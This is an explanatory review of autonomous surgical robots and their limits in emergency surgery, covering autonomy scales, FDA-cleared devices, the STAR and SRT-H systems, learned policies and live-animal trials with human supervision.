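# Robots that perform surgical steps without human control, and the ethical limits of their use in emergency surgery

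## What surgical autonomy means and why emergencies are different

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments inside a patient's body. The most widespread is the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons had performed more than 10 million procedures with it by 2022, according to Nagy and Haidegger's *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022). They control it by teleoperation, moving a pair of handles at a console while the robot's arms copy those movements inside the patient, scaled down and with the tremor filtered out. The robot makes no decisions, and *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an article on the meaning of autonomous surgery, calls the word "robot" a misnomer for a machine that only repeats human motion in a refined form.

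An autonomous surgical robot's software chooses each movement. A surgeon may set the goal, approve the plan and stand by to stop the robot, but does not steer the instrument. Experimental autonomous robots have carried out parts of operations on animal tissue and, in a few cases, on live animals. Two United States programmes now aim to automate emergency treatment, one for internal bleeding and one for stroke.

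News coverage can blur the difference between autonomous and human-controlled surgery. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries* (2026) opens by reporting that humanoid robots "have performed two surgeries in pigs for the first time", and neither the headline nor that sentence mentions a surgeon. The Next Web's headline, *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, also gives the impression that the robots acted alone, although the article immediately explains that a human controlled every move.

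*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that made headlines and was teleoperated throughout. Engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego built mounts that let a Unitree G1, a mass-market walking robot, hold ordinary laparoscopic instruments, the long thin tools of keyhole surgery. Working at a console and wearing a headset that showed the inside of the animal in three dimensions, one senior surgeon then removed two pigs' gallbladders. The surgeon's hand movements determined where the instrument tip went, and software calculated how the robot's wrist had to turn to move it there while the shaft kept pivoting around the small hole in the abdominal wall.

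The robot also did only part of the work. No clip applier fitted it, so the surgeons moved one robotic arm out of the way and clipped the gallbladder's duct and artery by hand. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* credits one of the two operations to two humanoids working side by side. According to the paper by Liang and colleagues, the second humanoid briefly held the camera and some tissue during the first operation, and a human assistant did most of the other assisting in both. The paper is more detailed and probably more reliable.

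### Tasks, steps and levels

Removing a gallbladder is an operation, clipping and cutting its duct and artery is one step of it, and placing a single clip is one task within that step. A robot can perform one task autonomously and be a passive tool for everything else. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* therefore treats autonomy as a property of individual tasks and only rarely of an entire procedure. The statement that a robot "operated autonomously" is unclear unless it specifies which part of the operation the robot did.

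Surgical autonomy is usually measured on a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, similar to the one for self-driving cars. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the scale. Western University, which employed one co-author, described the fully autonomous end as science fiction when it announced the proposal. Several groups have since produced their own versions. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a review of devices that the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed onto the market, explains the division of work most fully. It divides any operation into four jobs, which are thinking of possible actions, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. At level 0 the surgeon does all four, and at higher levels the machine does more of them.

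| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The surgeon works without a robot. | Gallbladder removal with hand-held keyhole instruments |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement. The robot steadies, scales or limits it. | The da Vinci, and by the same definition the humanoid in the pig operations |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon picks a preset action and supplies its settings. The robot carries it out. | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete |
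| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient. The surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out. | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery |
| 4: high-level autonomy | The robot selects the plan, and the surgeon approves it and supervises. The robot adjusts the plan on the way and can finish without help. | Hypothetical: a robot that plans and performs a gallbladder removal, and asks for a surgeon if the anatomy exceeds its safe limits |
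| 5: full autonomy | The robot decides on the whole operation and performs it with no prior approval. | Hypothetical: a robot that examines an injured patient, decides to open the abdomen and repairs the torn vessel |

### Rival versions of the scale

People who use this scale disagree about where existing machines fall on it, most clearly for robots that cut bone. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put it at level 4. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* puts dental robots that drill the jawbone along a planned path at level 2. The sequence is much the same each time. A clinician checks the plan, then watches the machine cut.

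The numbers differ because the two groups use different criteria. Gumbs and colleagues look at whether the machine or the surgeon's hand carries out the steps that alter tissue. They therefore also place laser eye surgery at level 4, since the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence after the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye. Lee and colleagues give more weight to who forms the plan and how freely the machine may depart from it. The eye laser would fit level 2 better under their definitions, because a human supplies the settings and the machine follows them.

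The papers also differ in scope. Gumbs and colleagues include machines that destroy a target in the brain with focused radiation, which Lee and colleagues exclude because nobody makes an incision. Gumbs and colleagues also describe the cardiac pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. They conclude that medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without calling them that.

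This argument has some merit, and it casts doubt on any claim that a machine acting on a patient unaided would be unprecedented, but the precedent is narrow. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that the autonomy in their surgical examples is programmed rather than learned. The laser works on an eye that the surgeon has fixed in place, and the mill works on a bone whose position the surgeon has matched to the plan beforehand. Neither machine has to identify tissue in an abdomen full of blood.

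Sources also disagree about the bottom of the scale. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* places surgeon-steered robots at level 0 with open surgery, while Lee and colleagues place them at level 1. The choice makes no difference to the patient, but it greatly changes any statistic about how many robots have "some" autonomy.

### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

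The best available count comes from Lee and colleagues. They collected the FDA's clearance decisions from January 2015 onwards and its register of device identifiers, and ran their last search on December 11, 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. They found 49 distinct robots and rated each at the highest level of autonomy that any of its capabilities reached.

Forty-two of the 49 systems (86%) were at level 1, four were at level 2, three (6%) were at level 3, and none were at level 4 or 5. The level 3 systems are the bone-milling TSolution One, a robot that proposes and positions needles for prostate biopsy, and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. None of these robots sutures or stops bleeding. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (Petrella and Rizzo, 2026) repeats the 6% figure without the list of robots and gives suturing as an example of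 what level 3 systems can do.

Two of the three level 3 robots were first cleared in 2011 and the third in 2015. In the last eight years of the period, the new robots with any autonomy were at level 2. The manufacturers' FDA submissions reported machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. Clinical test data accompanied the submissions for 19 robots, including all three at level 3.

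These counts exclude devices that reached the market after December 2023. Among later reviews, Petrella and Rizzo still quoted the 86% in January 2026, and *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* also places most clinical robots at the lower levels. But quoting the old count does not update it, so only repeating the search would show whether the numbers are still accurate for 2026.

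### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A level of autonomy describes how much of the work the robot does, while separate terms describe how closely a human supervises it. A human is in the loop when the robot must wait for a human to make or approve a decision before acting on it. A human is on the loop when the robot acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it or take over. A human is out of the loop when the robot acts and nobody can stop it or take over.

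One operation can use more than one of these arrangements. In robotic bone milling, the surgeon is in the loop while checking the plan and on the loop once the cutting starts. Shared autonomy deliberately mixes them, with the robot moving the instruments while a human keeps certain decisions, such as when to begin the next phase. The moment when control passes between the human and the robot is called a handover.

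A robot's level of autonomy does not necessarily determine whether a surgeon supervises it, and definitions of level 5, or full autonomy, differ on this point. Gumbs and colleagues define level 5 as having no human in the loop. For Lee and colleagues, a surgeon may supervise at any level and can step in even at level 5. They classify a robot as level 5 because it never needs that help. Under this second definition, a fully autonomous robot could still have a surgeon watching over it, and a much simpler one could run with nobody in the room.

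The level of autonomy affects what the supervisor has to do. Nagy and Haidegger point out that at level 2 the surgeon must both notice a problem and correct it. From level 3 upwards, the robot must recognise the problem itself and then either solve it or request a handover. Its reaction time then matters a great deal, and the reaction time of the surgeon who receives the request presumably does too.

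### What an emergency changes

A robot's level of autonomy is a poor guide to danger because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, risk depends on the procedure. Nagy and Haidegger try to address this by rating the robot's autonomy, the difficulty of the surroundings and the difficulty of the task on separate scales. On the scale of surroundings, rigid bone is in the middle and living soft tissue that moves and changes shape under the instruments is at the top. On the scale of tasks, moving pegs on a training board is at the bottom and suturing is one rung below the top. Their example for the highest rung is stopping acute bleeding, which requires clinical and anatomical knowledge and the ability to foresee what will happen next. An emergency operation for internal bleeding is therefore about as hard as their scheme allows in both surroundings and task, whatever the robot's level of autonomy.

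Emergencies are different for several reasons, and the first is time. During the pig operations, the team had to stop for more than three minutes twice in the first case and three times in the second, to reposition or recalibrate the robot or to change instruments. Such delays are tolerable in a planned experiment under anaesthesia, but may not be when a patient is bleeding to death.

Emergency surgery also begins without a detailed plan. A bone-milling robot starts from scans and a plan that a surgeon has had time to correct. An emergency patient may arrive with no usable scan, and the surgeon may learn what the injury is only after opening the body. Even then, the anatomy is often hard to make out, because blood covers the tissue and the camera lens, and injury or swelling has pushed organs out of place. A robot that recognises structures by their usual appearance loses much of the information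 it relies on.

The patient is also unstable. Blood pressure can collapse during the operation, and the surgical plan may then have to change, for instance from repairing an injury properly to only stopping the bleeding. Liang and colleagues decided in advance to abandon the robot and finish the operation by conventional means if the animal's circulation was unstable, if the view or working space was too poor to continue safely, or if the robot reached a technical limit. The first two conditions are common in emergency surgery.

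Many emergency surgery patients are unconscious, in shock or too confused to weigh a decision, so they cannot consent to surgery by a robot, let alone an experimental one. United States rules allow some emergency research without consent, under strict conditions.

A large part of the case for building autonomous surgical robots is that sometimes no surgeon is within reach. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* lists emergencies, and places where no expert surgeon is immediately available, among the intended uses. Michael Yip, one of the senior engineers on the humanoid project, told UC San Diego that he imagines such machines in remote communities and in search and rescue. Teleoperation could meet part of that need, but it depends on a fast, unbroken connection. Surgeons generally want a delay of less than 150 milliseconds. The humanoid lagged about 156 milliseconds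 behind the surgeon's hand even with the console beside the operating table, and distance adds to the delay. A robot that chooses its own movements can move without the connection, but it may still need someone to approve them first, and it is unclear who would do that where there is no surgeon.

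## How a robot carries out a surgical step by itself

An autonomous surgical robot repeats one cycle. A camera takes an image, software calculates where the instrument tip should go next, and a controller converts that target into joint angles and drives the motors. Teleoperated robots already have the controller but lack the software that chooses the target. Researchers have built this software in two main ways. In the engineered design, programmers write explicit rules for finding the tissue and placing each stitch. In the learned design, a neural network copies movements that people made while they operated.

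### The engineered design: STAR

The main example of the engineered design is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which researchers at Children's National, a paediatric hospital in Washington, D.C., built to sew intestine. In this task, called anastomosis, surgeons join two cut ends of intestine with a ring of stitches, which must be tight and evenly spaced so that nothing leaks into the abdomen. Peter Kim, the surgeon who led the project, says in Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* that a significant leak raises the risk of death three to ten times.

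Bowel stretches and slides, so a plan made before the operation soon becomes inaccurate. To let STAR track this movement, a person attaches small fluorescent markers to the bowel. A near-infrared camera follows the markers, while a second camera measures the shape of the surface in three dimensions. The computer plans a row of stitches between the markers, using preprogrammed rules about spacing and tension, and shifts the row when the markers move.

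The camera can still follow the markers when blood and tissue cover them. *A Biocompatible Near-Infrared 3D Tracking System* (Decker, Shademan and colleagues, 2017) reports a tracking error of 1.61 mm at 1 mm per second, and 1.71 mm with the markers covered. This is encouraging for emergency use, but someone must first find the right tissue and mark it.

In 2016 the team tested STAR on tissue from dead pigs and on four living pigs. All four animals survived without complications, according to Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*. This was open surgery, and the team held the bowel steady outside the body, in clear view of the cameras. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did, and Scientific American reported that its joins withstood nearly twice as much pressure as hand-sewn ones before leaking. STAR's fastest operation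 on a live pig took 35 minutes, while the surgeon's took 8.

Accounts differ on how much humans helped STAR. Strickland, in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, wrote that researchers intervened in about 40% of trials and that STAR did the whole job alone in the rest. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, a later paper by the STAR team (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), instead reports that 57.8% of the stitches in 2016 needed no adjustment. Both figures probably come from the same data, but the second implies a much less independent robot, because in an operation of about 20 stitches a human would have had to adjust about eight.

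Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington who was not involved in the work, called it a breakthrough but doubted its clinical value. He pointed out to Strickland that humans had placed the markers, and that surgeons often join bowel with staplers that finish in seconds. Peter Kim said in 2016 that, with the right partner, some of the technology could be in clinical use within two years. None of the level 3 robots the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023 could sew.

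### STAR inside the abdomen

The 2022 version worked through small openings, on bowel that hung inside the abdomen and moved with every breath. Saeidi and colleagues describe the following sequence.

1. The operator starts the planning. A neural network examines the last two seconds of marker movement to detect the pause between breaths.
2. During the pause, the camera system projects striped light onto the bowel and reconstructs its surface from the way the stripes bend.
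3. The software draws up stitch plans between the markers and discards any in which the tool would collide with tissue.
4. The operator chooses between evenly spaced stitches and a plan with extra stitches in the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.
5. The robot moves to the first position, places a stitch, waits for a human assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
6. The camera system measures the tissue again. If it has moved more than 3 mm, STAR asks the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it goes on to the next stitch.

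STAR did not detect missed stitches, so the operator had to notice them, move the tool a few millimetres through the computer interface and repeat the stitch. For surgery on live pigs, the team added more human checks, including approval before the needle fired.

The team compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel and then on live pigs. They counted an extra attempt when the operator corrected STAR's needle placement, or when a surgeon put the needle in and immediately pulled it out.

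| Who sewed | Tissue | Stitches | Extra attempts per stitch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 5 artificial bowels | 118 | 0.17 | 55 minutes |
| Surgeons with hand-held keyhole instruments | 4 artificial bowels | 111 | 1.03 | 51 minutes |
| Surgeons with a da Vinci | 4 artificial bowels | 139 | 0.44 | 32 minutes |
| STAR | 4 live pigs | 86 | 0.34 | 62 minutes |
| Surgeon with hand-held keyhole instruments | 1 live pig | 21 | 0.43 | 26 minutes |

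STAR placed 83% of its stitches in artificial bowel correctly at the first attempt, and Saeidi and colleagues give this figure in their introduction as the share of suturing it did autonomously. In live pigs the share fell to 66%, because the operator had to adjust 29 of the 86 stitches. The causes they list include swollen tissue that no longer fitted into the tool's jaw, gas leaking from the inflated abdomen, and a tool that bent under load. All of these problems, which did not arise with the artificial bowel, could occur in an injured patient.

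The surgeon who operated on the fifth pig placed only 57% of stitches correctly on the first attempt, so missed stitches are not unique to robots. But the surgeon saw and corrected errors in the same motion, while STAR needed someone else to watch for them.

In the live pigs, STAR took 36 minutes longer than the surgeon. About half of that time went to planning, which averaged 8.5 minutes, and human supervision, which averaged 10.2. Most of the rest came from the low speed limits the team had set for safety.

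STAR's clearest advantage was more even stitching. On artificial bowel, its stitch spacing varied by 26% around the average, compared with 45% for surgeons using hand-held instruments and 41% for those using the da Vinci. The evidence that this produced better joins in live animals is weaker. All four pigs survived the week of observation, and the healing tissue looked the same under the microscope as tissue from the surgeon's join. But when the team inflated the joins afterwards, two of STAR's four gave way, at 0.12 and 0.23 pounds per square inch. The other two and the surgeon's join held to 1.2, where the test stopped. Saeidi and colleagues report the average and conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks, but the individual results do not support this well.

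The team also tried replacing the markers with two neural networks that find the corners of the bowel in an ordinary camera image. The average error was 2.6 pixels, well within the tolerance of about 11. But the team trained the networks on 25 frames of a video of artificial bowel and tested them on 25 other frames of the same video.

A human can inspect an engineered plan before the needle moves, which makes the robot easier to supervise, but each new task needs new programming. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) makes this criticism of traditional autonomous systems, and it applies to STAR, whose suture planner would not help it clip an artery.

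### The learned design: imitation

A policy is the program that turns camera images and instrument positions into the robot's next movements. In the learned design it is a neural network, and engineers usually train it by imitation learning. People first operate the robot by teleoperation while a computer records what the cameras showed (o), where the instruments were (x) and what movement the person made next (a). The policy π contains millions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Over N recorded instants, training looks for the θ that makes this average as small as possible:

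(1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, xᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

The term π(oᵢ, xᵢ; θ) is the movement the policy would make at instant i, and ℓ measures how far it is from the movement the person made. The formula has no term for bleeding, bile ducts or the patient's survival. A policy scores well by moving as the demonstrators did, so it learns their habits along with their skill.

The formula also leaves out a problem called compounding error. The recordings contain only situations the demonstrators encountered. When the policy makes a small mistake, the camera shows a slightly unfamiliar scene. The policy is less accurate there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger.

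Errors can add up quickly when a policy doesn't recover from them. Suppose a policy makes T decisions in a row, each with a small probability ε of leading to an unfamiliar situation, and never recovers. A slip at the first decision spoils all T of them and a slip at the last spoils one, so the expected number of spoiled decisions is about ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which equals εT(T + 1)/2. This number roughly quadruples when T doubles. With 100 decisions and an ε of 0.1%, about five decisions are spoiled on average, compared with 0.1 if the policy recovered at once.

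One remedy is for the policy to make fewer decisions by predicting an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the policy uses a new camera image. In the formula, the single movement aᵢ becomes the sequence aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁ and so on up to the length of the chunk. A hundred movements in chunks of 20 take five decisions, although each is harder to get right. The robot also cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, ran several policies on a da Vinci and chose chunks of 20 movements by trial to balance responsiveness and stability.

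Another remedy is to record recoveries. Demonstrators deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as just beside the tissue it was meant to grasp, and show how to correct it. The recordings cover some of the situations the policy's own mistakes will lead to.

### SRT-H: a planner that gives instructions in words

The Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT) of 2024 applied imitation learning to single tasks on the da Vinci robot, such as tying knots. The da Vinci's cable-driven arms are not very accurate, so SRT's designers described movements largely relative to the instrument's current position. Zbinden and colleagues credit this approach with making the policies robust to the inaccuracy.

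SRT-H, where the H stands for hierarchy, extended the method from single tasks to a whole surgical step. The step was clipping and cutting the gallbladder's duct and artery, which is one part of removing the gallbladder. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025, *SRT-H*) tested it on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, and it succeeded on all eight. These were ex vivo organs, with no blood flow or breathing.

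The system divides the work between two policies. A high-level policy looks at the camera images and produces an instruction in words, and a low-level policy turns the instruction into movement. According to the project page of *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level policy has three outputs:

- a task instruction, which names the current task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me"
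- a correction flag, which determines which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the high-level policy processes the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera inside the abdomen, every three seconds. The low-level policy also receives images from two small cameras mounted near the instrument tips. This policy predicts about two seconds of movement at a time, and the robot carries out the first 20 movements of each prediction when clipping or cutting and about the first 30 when grasping.

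Because the planner gives its instructions in words, a human can replace one by speaking. A supervisor who sees the gripper drifting can tell the robot to move it left without taking over the controls.

### The 17 tasks and where the training data came from

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the recordings used to train SRT-H and lists the robot's 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right tube. After each clip or cut, it returns to a starting position, where people can load a new clip or change the tool. The 17 tasks are therefore one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight return movements.

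The dataset contains 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recovery demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. Zbinden and colleagues count 16,506 demonstrations in the version they used. The team got so many recordings from so few organs by repeating each task on the same tissue, with clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully close. They clipped or cut the tissue only on the last repetition.

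Several features of the set-up made the job easier than it would be in surgery. People dissected the tissue beforehand until both tubes were clearly visible. A third robot arm held the gallbladder still and almost vertical. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. The training data therefore contain no such cases, though a surgeon cannot exclude patients who have them.

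SRT-H learned from demonstrations by two research assistants without clinical jobs, whom a surgical resident had trained. One of them recorded 94% of the demonstrations. Learning mainly from one careful non-surgeon may be enough for clipping a visible tube, but it would be a poor way to learn judgement, which the recordings were not meant to teach.

The robot operated on an excised organ after training on recordings of people steering it, including the position of every instrument. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* describes this less precisely, saying that the robot had learned from videos of surgeries and operated on "a lifelike patient".

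### How well SRT-H worked

Kim and colleagues describe the eight runs as fully autonomous. The robot decided and moved without human help, but it paused for people to load clips and swap the clip applier for scissors, work a surgical nurse normally does.

The robot made mistakes and corrected them. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show the gripper missing the gallbladder and the clip applier overshooting its target. When the applier was about to enclose both tubes, the high-level policy redirected it to one. In another test, the team used red dye to imitate blood, which was absent from the policies' training data, and reports that the system still performed well. Dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a torn vessel, so this tested the system's response to unfamiliar colour more than to bleeding.

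The planner's accuracy varied with the type of output. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports 97% accuracy for the next task, 95% for whether a correction was necessary and 70% for which of 18 possible corrections to make. A wrong correction may move the instrument the wrong way. The planner can issue a new one three seconds later, which is soon enough to recover from a missed grasp but cannot undo a cut through the wrong tube.

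In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly. Both used instruments that mimicked clipping and cutting without doing either, so that they could work on the same tissue. STAR took more than twice as long as a surgeon in live pigs, but the two results are hard to compare because STAR was sewing bowel, which is a different task, and a live animal is a harder setting.

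### Why recovery matters more than perfection

According to the *SRT-H* project page, a longer procedure is more likely to fail because every task in it has to succeed. Suppose a robot completes each of 17 tasks 99% of the time and failures are independent. It then completes all 17 with a probability of 0.99¹⁷, or 84%. If it recovers from nine in ten failures, each task fails for good only 0.1% of the time, and the probability rises to 0.999¹⁷, or 98%. Recovery helps a less reliable robot more. At 90% per task, the probability of finishing the procedure is 17% without recovery and 84% with it.

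Real tasks vary in difficulty, and eight of these 17 only move an instrument back to its starting position. The robot can reopen its gripper and try again, but it cannot undo a cut, so a high average recovery rate is not very reassuring if the remaining failures are all irreversible. We also cannot tell from eight successes out of eight which of these figures is closest to the truth, since a robot that finished 84% of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in four.

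To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team removed one at a time, a procedure called ablation. There were four reduced versions:

- one without corrective instructions
- one without the cameras near the instrument tips
- one without the last stage of training, in which the planner learns from corrections that people make while the system is running
- one without the hierarchy, in which a single policy did everything

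Kim and colleagues report that the hierarchy improved recovery from bad positions. Zbinden and colleagues quote results on three of the tasks for the version without the extra cameras. It placed the first clip in all three trials, placed the third clip in two of three, and cut the duct in two of three. Nine trials is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that the endoscope alone gives a poor sense of depth.

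The standard da Vinci has no cameras on its instruments, and the organ in this experiment sat in an open frame with plenty of room. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* tries to do without instrument cameras by training a network on synthetic surgical scenes to reconstruct depth from the endoscope's two lenses. It claims performance comparable to or better than that of earlier methods.

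Clipping is also one of the easier surgical steps to learn. *SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for sewing with a needle and thread on a practice pad, describes SRT-H's tasks as notably less dexterous than suturing. In its experiments, each policy attempted ten complete sutures, and when a task failed, a person reset the scene before the next task. This is a sensible way to measure each task separately, but it prevents a failure in one task from affecting the next, so the success rates for single tasks are not the rate at which the robot could finish a whole suture alone.

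### Trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, so a person does not have to demonstrate every movement. The policy acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward when it makes progress, and adjusts to earn more. It can fail thousands of times without harming an animal, and it can learn recovery movements that no one thought to record.

In 2025, Long and colleagues tested policies trained in simulation in a live animal, on three tasks that assist a surgeon but are not themselves surgical steps. Longer sequences have mostly been tested only in simulation. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, cites a success rate of over 50% for a chain of specialised policies that performed complete suturing on a platform called SurgicAI, a task at which a single policy failed. *SutureBot* notes that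 this result was shown only in simulation.

The main obstacle is that simulated tissue does not behave like real tissue. Zbinden and colleagues note that even advanced simulators lack realistic models of organs made of several materials, and *SurgVIL* (2026) describes transfer from simulation to real surgical robots as difficult. A policy that learned to pull on simulated bowel may pull too hard on real bowel.

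Zbinden and colleagues tried a different kind of simulator, a neural network that predicts video. Given an image and the robot's next 12 movements, it generates the frames that should follow, then uses the last frame as the starting point for the next round. They used it only to test policies. On suturing tasks, success rates in the generated video correlated well with those on the real robot (r = 0.72), so the method is useful for comparing policies.

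The simulator's generated video overstated the success rates of all of them, by an average of 14 percentage points. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. When the researchers trained the simulator only on successful demonstrations, the error grew to 32.5 points. This is a strong reason to record failures as well as successes, and a reason not to accept a success rate from such a simulator as evidence of safety.

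### Getting more training data

SRT-H needed about 18,000 demonstrations to learn one step of one operation on one model of robot. Collecting that many for every emergency procedure would take a great deal of work, and much of the research published in 2026 is on ways to avoid it.

The most obvious source of more training data is existing surgical video. Hansen and colleagues point out that public collections such as Cholec80 contain video without the instrument movements. Those movements are the a in the training formula above, and without them plain imitation learning has nothing to copy. *SurgVIL* still uses open-source surgical videos, to help policies handle more varied scenes than a laboratory can record. Even if this works well, a video cannot show how hard the surgeon pulled. *Surgical WAM* (2026) instead addresses the shortage with a model meant to learn from less data.

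Research groups can also share recordings. Anyone can download ImitateCholec without registering, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that the data could help with other procedures, since many also involve grasping, clipping and cutting. They acknowledge that all the recordings come from one da Vinci system and one phase of surgery, and that it is uncertain whether policies trained on them would work on other robots.

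Another option is to take a general-purpose robot model, already trained on web data and on data from robots doing everyday jobs, and train it further on a little surgical data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, did this with only 160 demonstrations. Their robot assisted a surgeon by grabbing the thread after each stitch, pulling it through and letting go. They compared four kinds of policy, and the best was π0, a general-purpose model with prior training on images and language, which completed 92% of stitches with the surgeon. However, the surgeon did the sewing, and following a thread is a task that tolerates small errors.

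In *SutureBot*, by contrast, a compact policy called ACT, which had no such prior training, completed more of the individual suturing tasks than π0. The tasks may explain the difference, since general knowledge of objects probably helps more with grabbing a thread against a changing background than with driving a needle through an exact point. Neither result settles whether general-purpose models will reduce the surgical data an emergency robot would need.

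Surgeons may also be able to record demonstrations without a robot. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a surgeon operating on live rabbits with instruments that carried a motion logger. A policy trained on such demonstrations completed appendectomies in three of four live rabbits.

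## What the live-animal appendectomies show, and what small experiments can prove

The rabbit appendectomies tested a learned policy in living animals, whereas most tests of such policies used dead tissue, practice pads or simulators. A team in Seoul described them in a September 2026 preprint, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. The policy cut off the appendix with electrosurgery, which passes a high-frequency current through tissue to cut it and seal small vessels. The team believes that no learned policy had used electrosurgery in a living animal before. In the 2025 live-animal tests by Long and colleagues, the robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped vessels, all without electrosurgery. CU Medicine, the medical faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, also described those tests.

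The Seoul team used eight rabbits, four for demonstrations and four for the robot. A surgeon operated on the first four with ordinary keyhole instruments. A small sensor unit on each shaft recorded how the surgeon turned and tilted the instrument, how deep it reached and how far its jaws were open. The team recorded 1,003 attempts, discarded 154 (mostly for poor sensor data) and trained the policy on the remaining 849, which lasted about 135 minutes in total.

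In nearly all of these demonstrations, the surgeon pressed the electrosurgery pedal with the current switched off. The surgeon divided the appendix only in the last recording for each animal, so the policy had at most four examples of how tissue responds when the current cuts it.

On a single day, the policy then controlled two robotic arms in the other four rabbits, making one attempt in each.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
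|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the policy complete the appendectomy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time the policy fired the current | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Starting measurements within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |
| Alive after seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The team saw no gross abnormality in any of the animals during the week. This is useful because an electrical burn to nearby bowel can take days to turn into a hole. The result is evidence about the policy for only three of the rabbits, because people completed the fourth operation by hand.

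### What the surgeon still did

The robot performed a short part of each operation. The surgeon placed the instruments inside the rabbit, compared their starting position with the range covered by the demonstrations, and handed over control. The policy then moved both instruments by itself through the grasp, lift, approach and cut. The surgeon indicated the current phase by keypress and could take back control at any moment.

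The team calls this shared autonomy and does not claim full autonomy. The phases required the surgeon's input, and the surgeon supervised the robot's movements within them. The four phases also leave out parts of an appendectomy on a person, in which surgeons have to find the appendix and free it from its surroundings, and usually close the stump with a loop or staples so that bowel contents cannot leak.

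In two of the three successful cases, two of the six starting measurements were outside the range of the demonstrations, but the surgeon handed over control anyway. The policy's success from these unfamiliar positions is mildly encouraging, but the handovers also show that the check was closer to a recommendation than a requirement.

The fourth case stopped when the surgeon handed control to the policy. A robotic arm with several joints can hold an instrument tip in the same place with its joints bent in different ways, and some of these postures leave it little room to move. The left arm was in one of these postures at the handover, and software that enforces the joint limits stopped it before the policy could act on any tissue.

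The team attributes this failure to the controller, which is fair when judging how well the policy learned. But a patient needs the whole system to work, and by that measure the result is three out of four. The safeguard worked as intended, but it relied on having someone present who could finish the operation.

### Why the robot could not tell how far it had got

The policy's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds. An instrument moving towards the appendix looks much the same whether it is about to grasp or cut, so the policy needs separate information about the phase. In the original design, a second neural network, the phase predictor, estimated the phase from recent endoscope images. The phases always come in the same order, so the team allowed the predictor to move only forwards, which meant it could not correct a premature jump.

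The phase predictor went wrong before the live tests. On a rabbit cadaver, it typically reached the final phase within about 10.6 seconds and stayed there. In the live rabbits, the surgeon set the phase by keypress instead, and the team later compared the keypresses with the predictor's estimates. They matched on 24.6% of the steps under the policy's control, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random.

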